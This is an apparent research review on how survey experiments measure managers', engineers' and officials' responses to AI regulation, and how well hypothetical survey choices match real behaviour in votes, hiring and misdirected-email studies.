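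*How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the researchers' Brookings summary for a policy audience, repeats the claim about industries. It recommends attention to differences between sectors and reports that the trade-off appeared in healthcare and retail but not in the automotive industry. It also reports that all four texts reduced the intention to adopt AI, without mentioning that the agency estimate was not significant in 2019. The researchers do state that the findings focus on "manager intent and not on actual behavior".

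The managers in the general-law group had read that the bill "is expected to go into effect in 2020", but it did not. *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications* (Larsen and Lee, 2022) reports that the bill stalled after its introduction in 2019 and that its sponsors brought a new version to Congress in February 2022. The managers were therefore reacting to a law they believed was a few months away, and it had still not passed when the article appeared online. This means nobody can compare the 16% with what firms did under the act. The California privacy law did take effect in January 2020, so researchers could in principle have followed up the fourth group, but they surveyed the managers only once.

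### AI in firms since 2019

Companies now face a different decision from the one Lee and colleagues asked about in 2019, when managers estimated how many processes might use AI within a year. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, surveyed managers in the United States and the United Kingdom in November 2025. Nearly three-quarters reported that their team used AI at least a few times a week, and over 60% that most of their team members were active users. About 70% expected their team's use to grow over the next year, and fewer than 3% expected it to shrink. These figures can't be used to draw a trend line from 2019, because they measure something different from a count of processes and come from an online panel whose members are probably more comfortable with technology than other managers.

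The change still matters for how an official uses the older result. A rule introduced before a company adopts AI can lead it to postpone a project, which costs little. One introduced afterwards applies to tools people already use every day, and the company must decide whether to document, modify or remove them, or carry on as before. The 2019 questionnaire offered none of these options.

Managers have also heard far more about AI rules since 2019. In a survey of 300 US business leaders by the employment law firm Littler, 84% expected AI policy changes to affect their operations, up from 42% a year earlier (Bloomberg Law, *AI Policy Concerns Leapfrog DEI Worries in Survey of Executives*, 2026). The 2019 reminder that the law already applied to AI seems to have been news to some managers. The same reminder might have little effect today, because the control group would already have the law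 in mind.

### Managers as gatekeepers

Merritt and colleagues, who again included Yong Suk Lee, studied whether middle managers act as gatekeepers who can slow down AI in their teams even when senior executives want it. They did not test reactions to law, but their results suggest another way to read the 2019 experiment.

The researchers recruited people who supervised at least one employee and paid them $4.40 for a survey that took a median of about 22 minutes. After the managers answered questions about their teams, companies and existing plans, a computer assigned 1,995 people to one of three videos, each about two minutes long. Forty percent saw a control video with general facts about AI companies, 30 percent saw a summary of research on how AI raises productivity, and 30 percent saw a summary of research on how it could replace workers. After the video, the managers rated how likely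 they were to adopt, expand, slow or halt AI in their teams, whether they would argue for or against it, and how they expected staff numbers to change. The researchers combined related questions into indices and registered their main analyses in advance, which leaves less room for chance findings than 92 separate estimates do.

The productivity video had no significant effect on average. Most managers already had a good opinion of AI, so it gave them little new information. But it made managers whose teams rarely used AI more willing to argue for the technology, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

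The video on job losses had a large effect, reducing managers' intentions to adopt AI and their willingness to argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Roughly two in three managers who watched it scored below the control group's average. The managers shown the video also planned for less staff growth, by about 0.2 standard deviations. This pattern looks more like general caution than a calculation about costs, because a manager who believed that AI could do employees' work might be expected to hire fewer people but buy more AI. Lower perceived benefits and higher perceived risks appeared to contribute about equally to the drop in enthusiasm for AI, though that analysis rests on stronger assumptions than the experiment itself because the researchers did not randomise the managers' beliefs.

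On the same scale, the text on the Algorithmic Accountability Act reduced planned AI use in the 2019 experiment by about 0.2 standard deviations (0.55 divided by the standard deviation of 2.78). So a video that described no legal duty, cost or penalty changed managers' plans about twice as much. The comparison is loose, because an index built from several questions contains less noise than a single count, which tends to make its standardised effects larger. But it raises the possibility that part of the 2019 effect had nothing specifically to do with regulation, since managers may plan to use less AI after reading anything worrying about it. An experiment could check this by giving the control group an equally discouraging text that does not mention the law, such as a report of a competitor's failed AI project. The remaining difference between the groups would be a better estimate of the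 response to the rule.

Merritt and colleagues measured intentions immediately after the video, so they cannot tell how long the caution lasted. Two German studies looked at what happened afterwards. In one, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers told tax advisers how much of their profession's work machines could do. This raised the share planning to adopt AI tools by 9.4 percentage points but did not change hiring plans. The researchers then linked the answers to job advertisements from April to August 2025 and found no effect there either. That is consistent with the advisers' hiring plans, but job advertisements do not show whether those who newly planned to adopt AI bought any software.

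In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff tracked firms' actual adoption of AI over time. He gave randomly chosen firms in a large German survey information about either AI's productivity gains or how many firms in their industry used it. The information raised expectations of what AI could do, and a year later it had increased adoption in firms where the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. Answers from managers without that authority are less useful for forecasting what firms will do. Both experiments dealt with AI's usefulness, and nobody has shown that the same link holds when the information is about a legal duty.

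### A German choice experiment, and the missing one on rules

A text or a video changes one thing for each group, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the strictness of a rule from the agency behind it. A conjoint design would let researchers vary the two independently. Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer (2025) registered a conjoint experiment, *Determinants of AI Adoption among Workers and Firms*, in October 2025 and planned to run it over the following four weeks. They planned to ask 4,000 German firms to choose between two hypothetical AI applications five times, and 8,000 workers to do so ten times.

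The applications differ in eight attributes: where the company would use them, what they do, whether the company develops or buys them, whether a human makes the decisions or only observes, whether the employer or the employees proposed them, their main advantage, their total cost, and how predictable that cost is. Only a few attributes vary in each pair, so respondents don't have to compare long lists. The team mainly wants to know whether workers and firms care about different things. In a companion trial, *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance* (Ehrgott, Hottenrott and Lergetporer, 2025), the researchers return to the same managers three to four weeks later and tell a random group how readily workers in their sector accept AI. The team does not appear to have published results from either study.

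None of the attributes concerns regulation. The closest are the role of the human and the predictability of costs, since laws often require human oversight and a new law makes costs harder to predict. If firms turn out to avoid applications with unpredictable costs, that would support Lee and colleagues' suggestion that uncertainty about the law is itself a deterrent, but it would not show how much uncertainty any particular law creates.

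The sample size makes the design attractive to an official who wants to rank rules. The firms would make 20,000 choices. If two of the eight attributes vary in each pair, each attribute varies in about a quarter of the choices, or 5,000. Ignoring the correlation among one firm's answers, that is enough to estimate a preference to within one or two percentage points. Lee and colleagues had about 250 managers for each text and could not distinguish the effect of a general law from that of an agency rule.

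No published experiment seems to have shown managers randomly varied versions of the EU AI Act or of a US state AI law, even though companies have been preparing for such laws for years. Researchers could adapt the German questionnaire to do this with fairly small changes. They could replace some of its attributes with features of a rule, such as who carries out the audit, which systems it covers and how large the fine is. They would need to give costs in euros, because Ehrgott and colleagues use only "low", "medium" and "high", which are too vague for calculating how much a firm would pay to avoid an audit. They would also have to let firms reject both options, since the questionnaire's forced choices cannot show how many firms would give up the application altogether. Lee and colleagues tried to answer that question with their count of business processes.

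## Engineers and officials as respondents, and who can answer for an organisation

To comply with an AI rule, a company depends on its engineers, who build the system and keep the records an auditor would read. The rule's effect also depends on officials, who decide what to demand and how strictly to enforce it. Researchers have studied both groups, mostly with ordinary surveys and sometimes with small experiments.

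### Eleven dilemmas and a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a written standard, the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), changes what engineers say they would do. The ACM, a professional society, had just updated the code for the first time since 1992.

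The researchers first tried asking people about their own dilemmas, but pilot interviews suggested that engineers might not remember them or might not want to discuss them face to face. So they adapted cases from an online forum for programmers and from an earlier study of business students. Two of the final eleven vignettes resembled real scandals, one a dispute over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home and the other Volkswagen's "Dieselgate", in which software cut a car's emissions only when it detected a test.

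The respondents were 63 students on a software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. They imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A random half read that the backbone of the company's culture was strong ethical standards, and the others read that it was the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. For each vignette, respondents chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

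McNamara and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the eleven vignettes, among either students or professionals. They concluded that they had no evidence that the code influences decisions. That is accurate, but it is easy to misread as evidence that the code has no influence, and the groups were too small to show that. The answers to the Dieselgate vignette illustrate the problem:

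| Would build software that evades the test | With the code | Without the code | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) | +5 | −13 to +24 |
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | −3 | −23 to +16 |

The professionals' answers are compatible with the code cutting willingness to cheat by 13 percentage points or raising it by 24. In a vignette about collecting user data, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not. A gap of 16 or 17 points would matter a great deal to a regulator, but the sample is too small to distinguish it from chance.

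When respondents split evenly on a single vignette, the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 percentage points for professionals and 25 for students. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the code moved about 27% of professionals or 35% of students from one answer to the other, and the shift would have to be larger after correcting for eleven tests. A paragraph in a questionnaire rarely changes that many answers. Detecting a shift of 5 points would take roughly 1,570 people in each group.

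The researchers could have got more precise estimates from the same respondents by combining the eleven vignettes each person answered into an index of how often they chose the action closest to the code. If each person's answers were unrelated to each other, the margin of error for professionals would shrink from 19 points to about 6. In practice it would shrink less, because people who cut corners in one case probably do so in others.

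The control group also read that the company valued strong ethical standards, and 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for an organisation's success. The experiment therefore compares a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, and would not detect an effect common to both. A code of ethics also carries no fines or inspections, so the result is weak evidence of how engineers would respond to a statutory duty.

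When McNamara and colleagues asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of those 19 had agreed to build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting a decision to a notorious case may work better than a code of ethics. But knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Researchers could test the idea by giving a random half of respondents a short report of the scandal.

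Two in five professionals said they would write software to pass a test dishonestly, just after reading that the company had strong ethical standards. For anyone designing AI audits, that share may be more useful than the lack of a treatment effect.

### What developers report about their own work

Miklian, of the University of Oslo, and Hoelscher, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), have since surveyed developers in and around Silicon Valley. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports 421 complete responses, which the survey firm RIWI collected by smartphone in mid-2024. The study is a descriptive survey, not an experiment. It counts the answers and compares groups such as large and small firms.

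Researchers asked developers what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, for example by building a security feature that could be used for surveillance. About 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. The researchers suggest that job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that somebody else would build it anyway may explain why most would go ahead. They cannot tell which, because every developer considered the same situation. A survey experiment could vary whether the feature breaks a law, or whether the law protects an engineer who refuses.

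Comparisons between groups are hard to interpret for the same reason. At small startups, 38% of developers thought their product was currently having a net negative effect on society, compared with 11% at large firms. Miklian and Hoelscher acknowledge that startups may build riskier products, or that employees of large firms may be more careful about admitting harm. They also warn that their sample is neither random nor perfectly representative, so the usual margin of error for 421 people, about 4 points, would make the 74% look more certain than it is.

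Other recent work on practitioners is also mainly descriptive. Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees across five continents, including concerns about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) found that 57% of 217 software practitioners said their organisation's software raised ethical concerns to some extent, though only 8% reported several issues. These studies can help researchers write realistic vignettes, but they do not estimate how a particular rule would change engineers' conduct.

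One difficulty is recruiting engineers. *Worse Than Spam* (2017), a paper on sampling software developers, explains that random sampling is usually impossible unless a company or institution lets researchers use its list of employees. Even then, most people don't take part. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to a survey and analysed responses from 331, about 8%. Recruiting for laboratory studies is harder still. *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025), a study of how developers handle privacy requirements in code, had 30 participants, 16 of whom came through other people's recommendations. The researchers stopped recruiting when no one else signed up.

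### Officials

Elected officials are easier to list than engineers, and surveys of them can be fairly large. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of officials in US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that specialises in such surveys, drew random samples and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

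The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Republican support rose from 43% to 68%, and Democratic support from 75% to 84%. Across both years, 52% thought that auditing hiring systems for bias would be beneficial, while 80% favoured stricter data privacy rules.

These are surveys, not experiments, so they show that opinion differed between the two years but not why. By the usual formula, the 18-point rise has a margin of error of about 6 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. But other things also changed between the two springs, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

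The surveys included one small experiment, which the researchers reported in an appendix. A random group of officials first read that some children born in their community today might still be alive in 2100. Everyone then rated AI's overall effect on the United States until 2100 on a five-point scale. Those who had read the prompt were 0.12 points more positive, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.034 to 0.273. This null result is more informative than the one from the ACM study, because the sample of about a thousand respondents was large enough to rule out an increase of more than about a quarter of a point. The experiment did not measure support for regulation.

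Local officials may also be the wrong people to ask about AI rules. Of those surveyed, 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 54% did not feel adequately informed to make them. Policy ratings from such officials are closer to citizens' opinions than to forecasts of what an agency would do.

State legislators are closer to the decisions. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran a field experiment with more than 7,300 state legislative offices, in partnership with an AI think tank. Their emails about AI policy contained a story, expert information or just background on the think tank, and the researchers recorded whether anyone clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar. They report in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a post on a London School of Economics blog,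 that stories were as persuasive as expert information. But clicks and registrations measure attention more directly than persuasion, and the person who clicks may be an aide rather than the legislator.

*How new issues become polarized*, a study of partisanship in AI policy, uses survey answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states. If those legislators had been split into two groups for an experiment, the margin of error for the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question would have been about 17 points. A field experiment can reach thousands of offices because nobody has to agree to take part, but it can only measure simple actions.

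Officials may answer differently from the people they regulate. In *The Thin Green Line*, Rorie, Rinfret and Pautz (2015) gave regulators and people in the regulated industries two randomised vignettes about environmental law. In one, a regulator issued a citation to a company that had broken the rules. In the other, a compliance manager broke the rules. The two groups differed in whether they would do the same as the character and in their reasons.

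That result should worry an agency that plans to test a draft AI rule on its own staff. Officials know the statute better than most companies do, but the agency needs to learn how a compliance manager would act, and officials' answers to that question differ from those of the regulated side. Researchers could use the same design for AI rules by asking regulators to predict how companies would respond to each version of a vignette, then comparing those predictions with companies' own answers. A large gap would show officials where to check their intuitions about industry, although companies might answer strategically.

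### Can the public stand in for decision-makers?

Officials, executives and engineers are hard to recruit, so researchers often use members of the public instead. To see whether this matters, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that had been run on both political elites (current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and similar people) and a public or convenience sample. Only 19 of 162 treatment effects (12%) differed significantly between the two groups after correcting for the number of tests. On this evidence, elites and the public react to experiments in much the same way.

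Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result held up under many checks but was less reassuring than it looked. When they removed 23 effects that came from placebos, non-political questions or checks on the experiment itself, and combined similar effects from the same study, the share of effects that differed between elites and the public rose to 23% (21 of 90).

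Their more serious objection is that most of the treatments hardly affected anyone. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on elites. If both groups ignore a sentence in a vignette, its effect is zero in both, and the groups appear to agree. Effects differed significantly between the two groups for 43% of the treatments that affected the public and 63% of those that affected elites.

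Those last percentages probably overstate the disagreement. Some treatments count as having moved elites because chance inflated their estimated effect, which also widens the gap with the public. Guntermann and Lenz caution that 28 and 30 are small numbers. But the 12% does not show that elites and the public respond alike 88% of the time, because many of the elite samples are small, and failing to detect a difference in a small sample is weak evidence of similarity.

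It is reasonable to expect decision-makers and the public to respond similarly when the answer depends on motives that most people share. Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all the groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. Guntermann and Lenz's results hint at the same pattern. When they left out treatments that tested well-known psychological biases, the share of effects that differed between decision-makers and the public rose from 23% to 30%. The decision to hire an AI auditor depends less on such shared tendencies and more on knowledge that the public lacks, such as what the audit would cost and how the company handled the last regulation.

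Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed members of the public, not politicians or executives, in their seven-country conjoint experiment on AI rules. Among the 1,632 respondents who were well educated, well paid and in managerial or professional jobs, the advantage of safety-first proposals was 8.5 percentage points smaller than among the 6,446 with none of those characteristics. That difference is about 70% of the 12-point effect in the whole sample. The first group's preference for government authority over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger, although the preference in the whole sample was only about 3 points.

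The researchers describe this comparison as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance. It still shows that the make-up of a sample can matter as much as the attribute under study. The direction of the safety preference was broadly shared, so a general sample might have told an official which objective people with professional jobs prefer, but it would have given the wrong estimate of how strongly they prefer it. Even the respondents with professional jobs answered as citizens, and a manager can favour government oversight of AI in general and still advise an employer to avoid it.

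Engineers' values may differ from the public's more than managers' values do. Selling and Strimling (2026), in *Shaping AI from within*, conclude from existing studies and new data that AI developers' values and ideological orientations differ significantly from the broader public's. Adjusting a public sample for age, education and income might not remove this difference, because engineers may hold different values from other people with the same education and income.

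Researchers can still use a public sample for preliminary tests of whether a description of a rule is clear, whether people notice the sentence that varies, and whether naming a law changes what they assume about enforcement. Surveying a few hundred members of the public costs little, and it can show that nobody notices the difference between two versions. Far fewer compliance officers are available, and the researchers may not get a second chance to ask them.

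### One answer for a whole company

Recruiting a real executive solves only part of the problem, because companies seldom leave a decision such as an AI audit to one person. The legal department judges whether the rule applies. The product team has to give the auditor access to its systems and may have to delay a launch. Finance approves the cost, and the board may have to accept the remaining risk. Lee and colleagues asked each manager in their US panel what the company would do, regardless of the manager's role in the decision.

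An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a company hires an auditor on time only if legal, product, finance and the board all agree, and each has an 80% chance of agreeing. A survey that reaches any one of them and asks about their own position finds 80% support. If the four decide independently, the chance that the company hires the auditor is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

If the four always think alike, the probability that the company complies is 0.80. If any one of them can insist on compliance, as a powerful general counsel might, it is 1 − 0.2⁴, or more than 0.99. The same survey answer fits all three figures because it doesn't show how the company combines its members' views.

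A treatment's effect on individuals can also differ from its effect on their organisation. Suppose a higher fine raises the lawyers' chance of agreeing from 0.80 to 0.95 and changes nobody else's mind. In the company where all four must agree and each decides independently, the chance of hiring the auditor rises by only 8 points, from 0.41 to 0.49, because the others still block the audit about half of the time. If the fine raises all four chances to 0.95, the company's chance rises by 40 points, to 0.81. So an accurate estimate of how individuals respond can be too high or too low for the organisation, and a larger sample of individuals doesn't correct this.

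Miklian and Hoelscher asked developers how much the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs and values influence the design of products, and 81% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The share was slightly higher in large firms than in startups. Developers may overestimate their leaders' influence, but if they are even roughly right, an engineer's opinion of an audit duty is weak evidence of whether the company will comply. An engineer may still be the best person to ask whether the records an auditor needs exist.

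The first remedy is to match the question to the respondent. A lawyer can say whether a rule covers a described system, an engineer can estimate how long the documentation would take, and a finance director can say what cost would need board approval. Researchers can also ask who would make the decision and whether the respondent took part in the last one like it, since the respondent's authority mattered in Menkhoff's German experiment. The problem is much smaller where one person makes the decision. In Germany, for instance, researchers have presented hypothetical job applicants to the employers who do the hiring.

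If a decision is shared, researchers could survey several people in each company. They should then show everyone in a company the same version of the rule, because colleagues may compare notes and a real rule would reach all of them. This makes the estimates less precise. Suppose four people in each of 100 companies answer, and the correlation between colleagues' answers is 0.5. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 400 answers give as much precision as 400 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 160 independent ones. Surveying more people per company would give a better picture of each organisation, but adding companies would narrow the margin of error more.

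A group exercise would come closer to the real process. Researchers could give a company's lawyer, product manager, finance director and a board member the same draft rule and ask them to agree on a response. Each company would have to spare four senior people to produce one answer, and few are likely to do so. Rost and Stephany obtained usable answers from about 12% of the German firms they contacted, even though they needed only one respondent per firm.

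### When there are only ten companies

These methods need enough companies to compare, and there are too few developers of the most advanced AI. Suppose a rule like the Illinois audit duty covered ten companies, and all ten took part in an experiment. Researchers randomly assign five to read about a low fine and five to read about a high one, then ask each whether it would hire an auditor early. For the result to be significant at the 5% level in a standard exact test, the number of companies answering yes would have to differ by at least four between the two groups, which is an effect of 80 percentage points.

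With six companies the test could never reach that level, because there are only 20 ways to divide them into two groups of three. Even if all three companies in the high-fine group said yes and the other three said no, chance alone would produce a split that extreme, in one direction or the other, in 2 cases out of 20, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

Researchers could get more information by showing each company's representative many pairs of rules, as in a conjoint experiment. They could then estimate fairly well how these ten people choose between rules. If the rule will cover only these ten companies, the researchers don't need to generalise to other firms. But one unusual company would be a tenth of the total, and an average over ten very different businesses may describe none of them. For a rule that covers so few firms, an official probably learns more by asking each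 company detailed questions about its own plans and checking the answers against documents.

It is also hard to promise anonymity to such a small group. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of practitioners in responsible AI, reported employers, job titles, technologies and locations only in general terms, because the field is so small that readers might otherwise recognise people. A table of ten AI developers by size and country would identify most of them.

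Respondents know this, so they have reason to be cautious or to clear their answers with the legal department first. A cleared answer may represent the company better than one engineer's private view, but the lawyers who approve it will have the regulator in mind.

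## Tests of hypothetical choices against real ones

Even when the right person in a company answers a survey carefully, their choice of answer has no consequences for them. A validation study tests how much this matters by comparing a survey experiment's estimates with what people did in a matching real decision. Researchers have run such tests on votes, job applications, misdirected emails and disputes over land, and the results range from close agreement to none.

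Survey results can agree with real choices in several ways. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, distinguish between effects that have the same size in both, effects that only point in the same direction, and attributes that have the same order of importance. Forecasting requires the right effect size, which is the hardest of these to get, and the right level, such as the share of firms that comply. A survey can be right about the effect of a change and wrong about the level, or the reverse.

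### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities decided by referendum whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, then voted to accept or reject each one by secret ballot. Hainmueller and colleagues compared five survey formats against these votes, which covered thousands of applicants.

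In 2014 the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens by telephone from the municipalities that had held the referendums. Each respondent judged invented applicants on ten screens. The descriptions covered the seven attributes on the old leaflets, in the same order: sex, country of origin, age, years since arrival, education, language skills and integration. For the comparison, they used respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

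In the real votes, origin mattered far more than anything else. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia about 15 to 19 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. High education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, while sex, age and years since arrival made almost no difference.

The survey formats described applicants in either a paragraph or a table and showed either one or two applicants per screen. One format also required respondents to choose between the two applicants. The table below compares the survey estimates of 21 attribute effects with those from the referendums.

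| Format | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, two applicants | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paragraph, two applicants | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Table, two applicants, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| Paragraph, one applicant | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Table, one applicant | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Table, two applicants, forced choice (university sample) | 7 | 28 | not possible |

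The paired conjoint, the best format, reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet, but none of its estimated effects of origin was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Hainmueller and colleagues think respondents' effort explains the difference. Respondents who saw one applicant at a time often accepted everybody, which reveals no preference about origin. Those who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task. This explanation fits the data, but people who wanted to look tolerant would also accept everybody, and the study was not designed to separate the two explanations.

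An average gap of 2 points is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the true effects were close to zero. Suppose that four of the 21 effects were 17 points each and the rest averaged 1 point, which is roughly the pattern in the referendums. A guess that no attribute mattered would then be off by about 4 points on average. The paired conjoint improved on that guess, but the formats that showed one applicant at a time did not. Accuracy in predicting the votes on particular applicants is a better test. Predictions based on the referendum data themselves correlated with the actual share of rejections at 0.58, and predictions based on the paired conjoint reached 0.44.

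The choice of respondents mattered as much as the format. The researchers repeated the forced-choice version with students and staff of a university in Zurich, who showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalised Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. Most of the students would have been children when the referendums ended. A survey of this group alone would have missed the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants that dominated the real votes.

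This setting was unusually well suited to comparing survey answers with real votes. The leaflet held nearly everything that most voters knew about an applicant, so the researchers could copy it into the questionnaire. They could also measure what had driven the real votes, which is rarely possible when people choose a candidate or a product for reasons nobody recorded. Each voter decided alone and in secret, and accepting or rejecting an applicant had no personal consequences for the voter. The gap of more than ten years between the votes and the survey made the test harder, though other surveys suggest that attitudes to immigration had stayed fairly stable. Naturalisation was also a sensitive topic, so people might have hidden their views.

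### German employers and their applicants

Forster and Neugebauer (2024) report a very different result in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. Their test was stricter in one respect, because they surveyed the same organisations whose behaviour they had observed. Between February and November 2022 they sent fictitious applications to 3,002 German companies advertising apprenticeships, one to each company. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name and whether the applicant had dropped out of college. They then recorded which applicants were invited to an interview or an assessment.

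Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same employers to an online survey, without telling them about the earlier application. Of the employers, 480, or 16%, completed it. Each recruiter read eight profiles, each with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and rated how likely they were to invite each applicant. The recruiter then saw all eight together and decided whom to invite. These two steps copied the procedure recruiters had described in interviews before the study.

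In the field, employers invited applicants with Turkish names 7 points less often, while in the survey the difference was 0.1 points. The gap between the two estimates has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 to 11.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had expected the survey to match the field better on education, since nobody needs to feel embarrassed about judging an applicant's schooling. But compared with applicants who had only finished school, college dropouts did 2.8 points better in the field, which was not statistically significant, and 5 points worse in the survey, which was significant.

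Forster and Neugebauer then looked for recruiters whose answers came closer to the field result. They separately examined those who had little inclination to give socially desirable answers, those who had spent longer on the profiles, those who took surveys seriously, and those who found the profiles realistic. None of these groups showed the penalty for Turkish names. The survey also matched the field result no better among recruiters who alone decided whom to invite, but that group had only 79 members, so the test was weak. Another check used only the employers who took part in both experiments. A field experiment with 480 applications has a margin of error of about 9 points, so on its own it could neither confirm nor rule out a 7-point penalty.

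Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, rejected the whole comparison because the two experiments differed in more than whether the choice was real. Every applicant in the field experiment had satisfactory grades and parents in skilled work. The survey also included applicants with better and worse grades, from richer and poorer families, and with a lower school certificate. Only 310 of the 3,840 profiles, or 8%, matched the field applicants on these points, and recruiters judged 272 of those after seeing profiles that did not match. The names and photographs also differed, and recruiters in the survey knew they were in a study.

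Forster and Neugebauer (2025) replied in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* that identical materials would have alerted employers to the earlier application. Real vacancies also attract applicants with the lower certificate, so including them made the survey more like the set of applications a recruiter reads. When they controlled for the names and photographs, the estimated penalty for Turkish names stayed close to zero, although the photographs influenced who received an invitation.

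Pickett's strongest argument is about the mix of applicants. The effect of one attribute can depend on the others, as it did in the experiment on women candidates. The data cannot show whether this happened here, because an estimate from the 310 matching profiles would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Schimke, Annen and Hochmuth (2025), in *Too Soon to Dismiss?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the original results did not hold in every robustness check and that effects differed between occupational fields. They conclude that surveys of this kind remain useful for studying hiring if researchers allow for these differences. But dividing the sample by field leaves very few employers in some of them, with only 64 in electronics.

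Which side is right hardly matters to an official who wants a forecast. If differences in grades, names and photographs were enough to hide a 7-point effect, a survey about an AI rule has the same problem on a larger scale, because it will differ from the eventual decision in many more ways.

The absence of an ethnic penalty in the survey experiment is also better supported than the result on education, because another team found the same pattern. *Are Survey Experiments as Valid as Field Experiments in Management Research?* (Wulff and Villadsen, 2019) describes a field experiment on ethnic discrimination in recruitment and two survey experiments that followed it. According to Forster and Neugebauer, discrimination appeared in the field but not among respondents from an online panel. Forster and Neugebauer knew of no earlier field experiment on college dropouts, so their education result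 still needs to be replicated.

### Saying yes more often than doing it

In Switzerland, the survey estimated effects well but levels poorly. The paired conjoint implied a rejection rate of about 21%, while voters had rejected 37%. In Germany, the levels were close, with an invitation rate of 59% in the survey and 54% in the field, but the estimated effects were wrong. The close match may be partly luck, since the mix of applicants differed. In any case, a survey that matches the real level doesn't thereby show that its estimated effects are right.

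Stated and actual rates of a behavior usually do not match either. *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?* (Petzold and Wolbring, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly divided 280 students at the University of Mannheim into two groups. Half received a real email that seemed to have been sent to them by mistake. It told someone else that they had a month to accept a scholarship. The other half saw a picture of such an email and said how likely they would be to point out the mistake. Two-thirds said they definitely would, but 37.9% of those who received the email did. Some of the real emails may have landed in spam folders, which would make the true gap smaller.

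In the United States, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what employers said about hiring former offenders with how they treated actual applicants. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, more than 60% said they would be willing to hire somebody recently convicted of a drug crime, but fewer than 20% offered such an applicant an interview.

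| Decision | Said they would | Did | Did ÷ said |
|---|---|---|---|
| German employers: invite the applicant | 59% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Swiss voters: accept the applicant | 79% | 63% | 0.80 |
| Mannheim students: point out the misdirected email | 66.5% | 37.9% | 0.57 |
| US employers: consider an applicant with a drug conviction | over 60% | under 20% | under 0.33 |

No single discount would correct all of these. If we applied the ratio from the email study to the US employers, we would predict that 34% of them offered an interview, but fewer than 20% did.

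Part of the American gap arises because the two measures differ. As Forster and Neugebauer point out, the survey asked about hiring, while the field test counted interviews. This should have made the gap smaller, since an interview commits an employer to less than a job does. But the survey question left out competing applicants, and an employer can sincerely be willing to hire a former offender yet prefer someone else every time. Similarly, a company could sincerely say it is willing to commission an AI audit but spend the budget on other projects.

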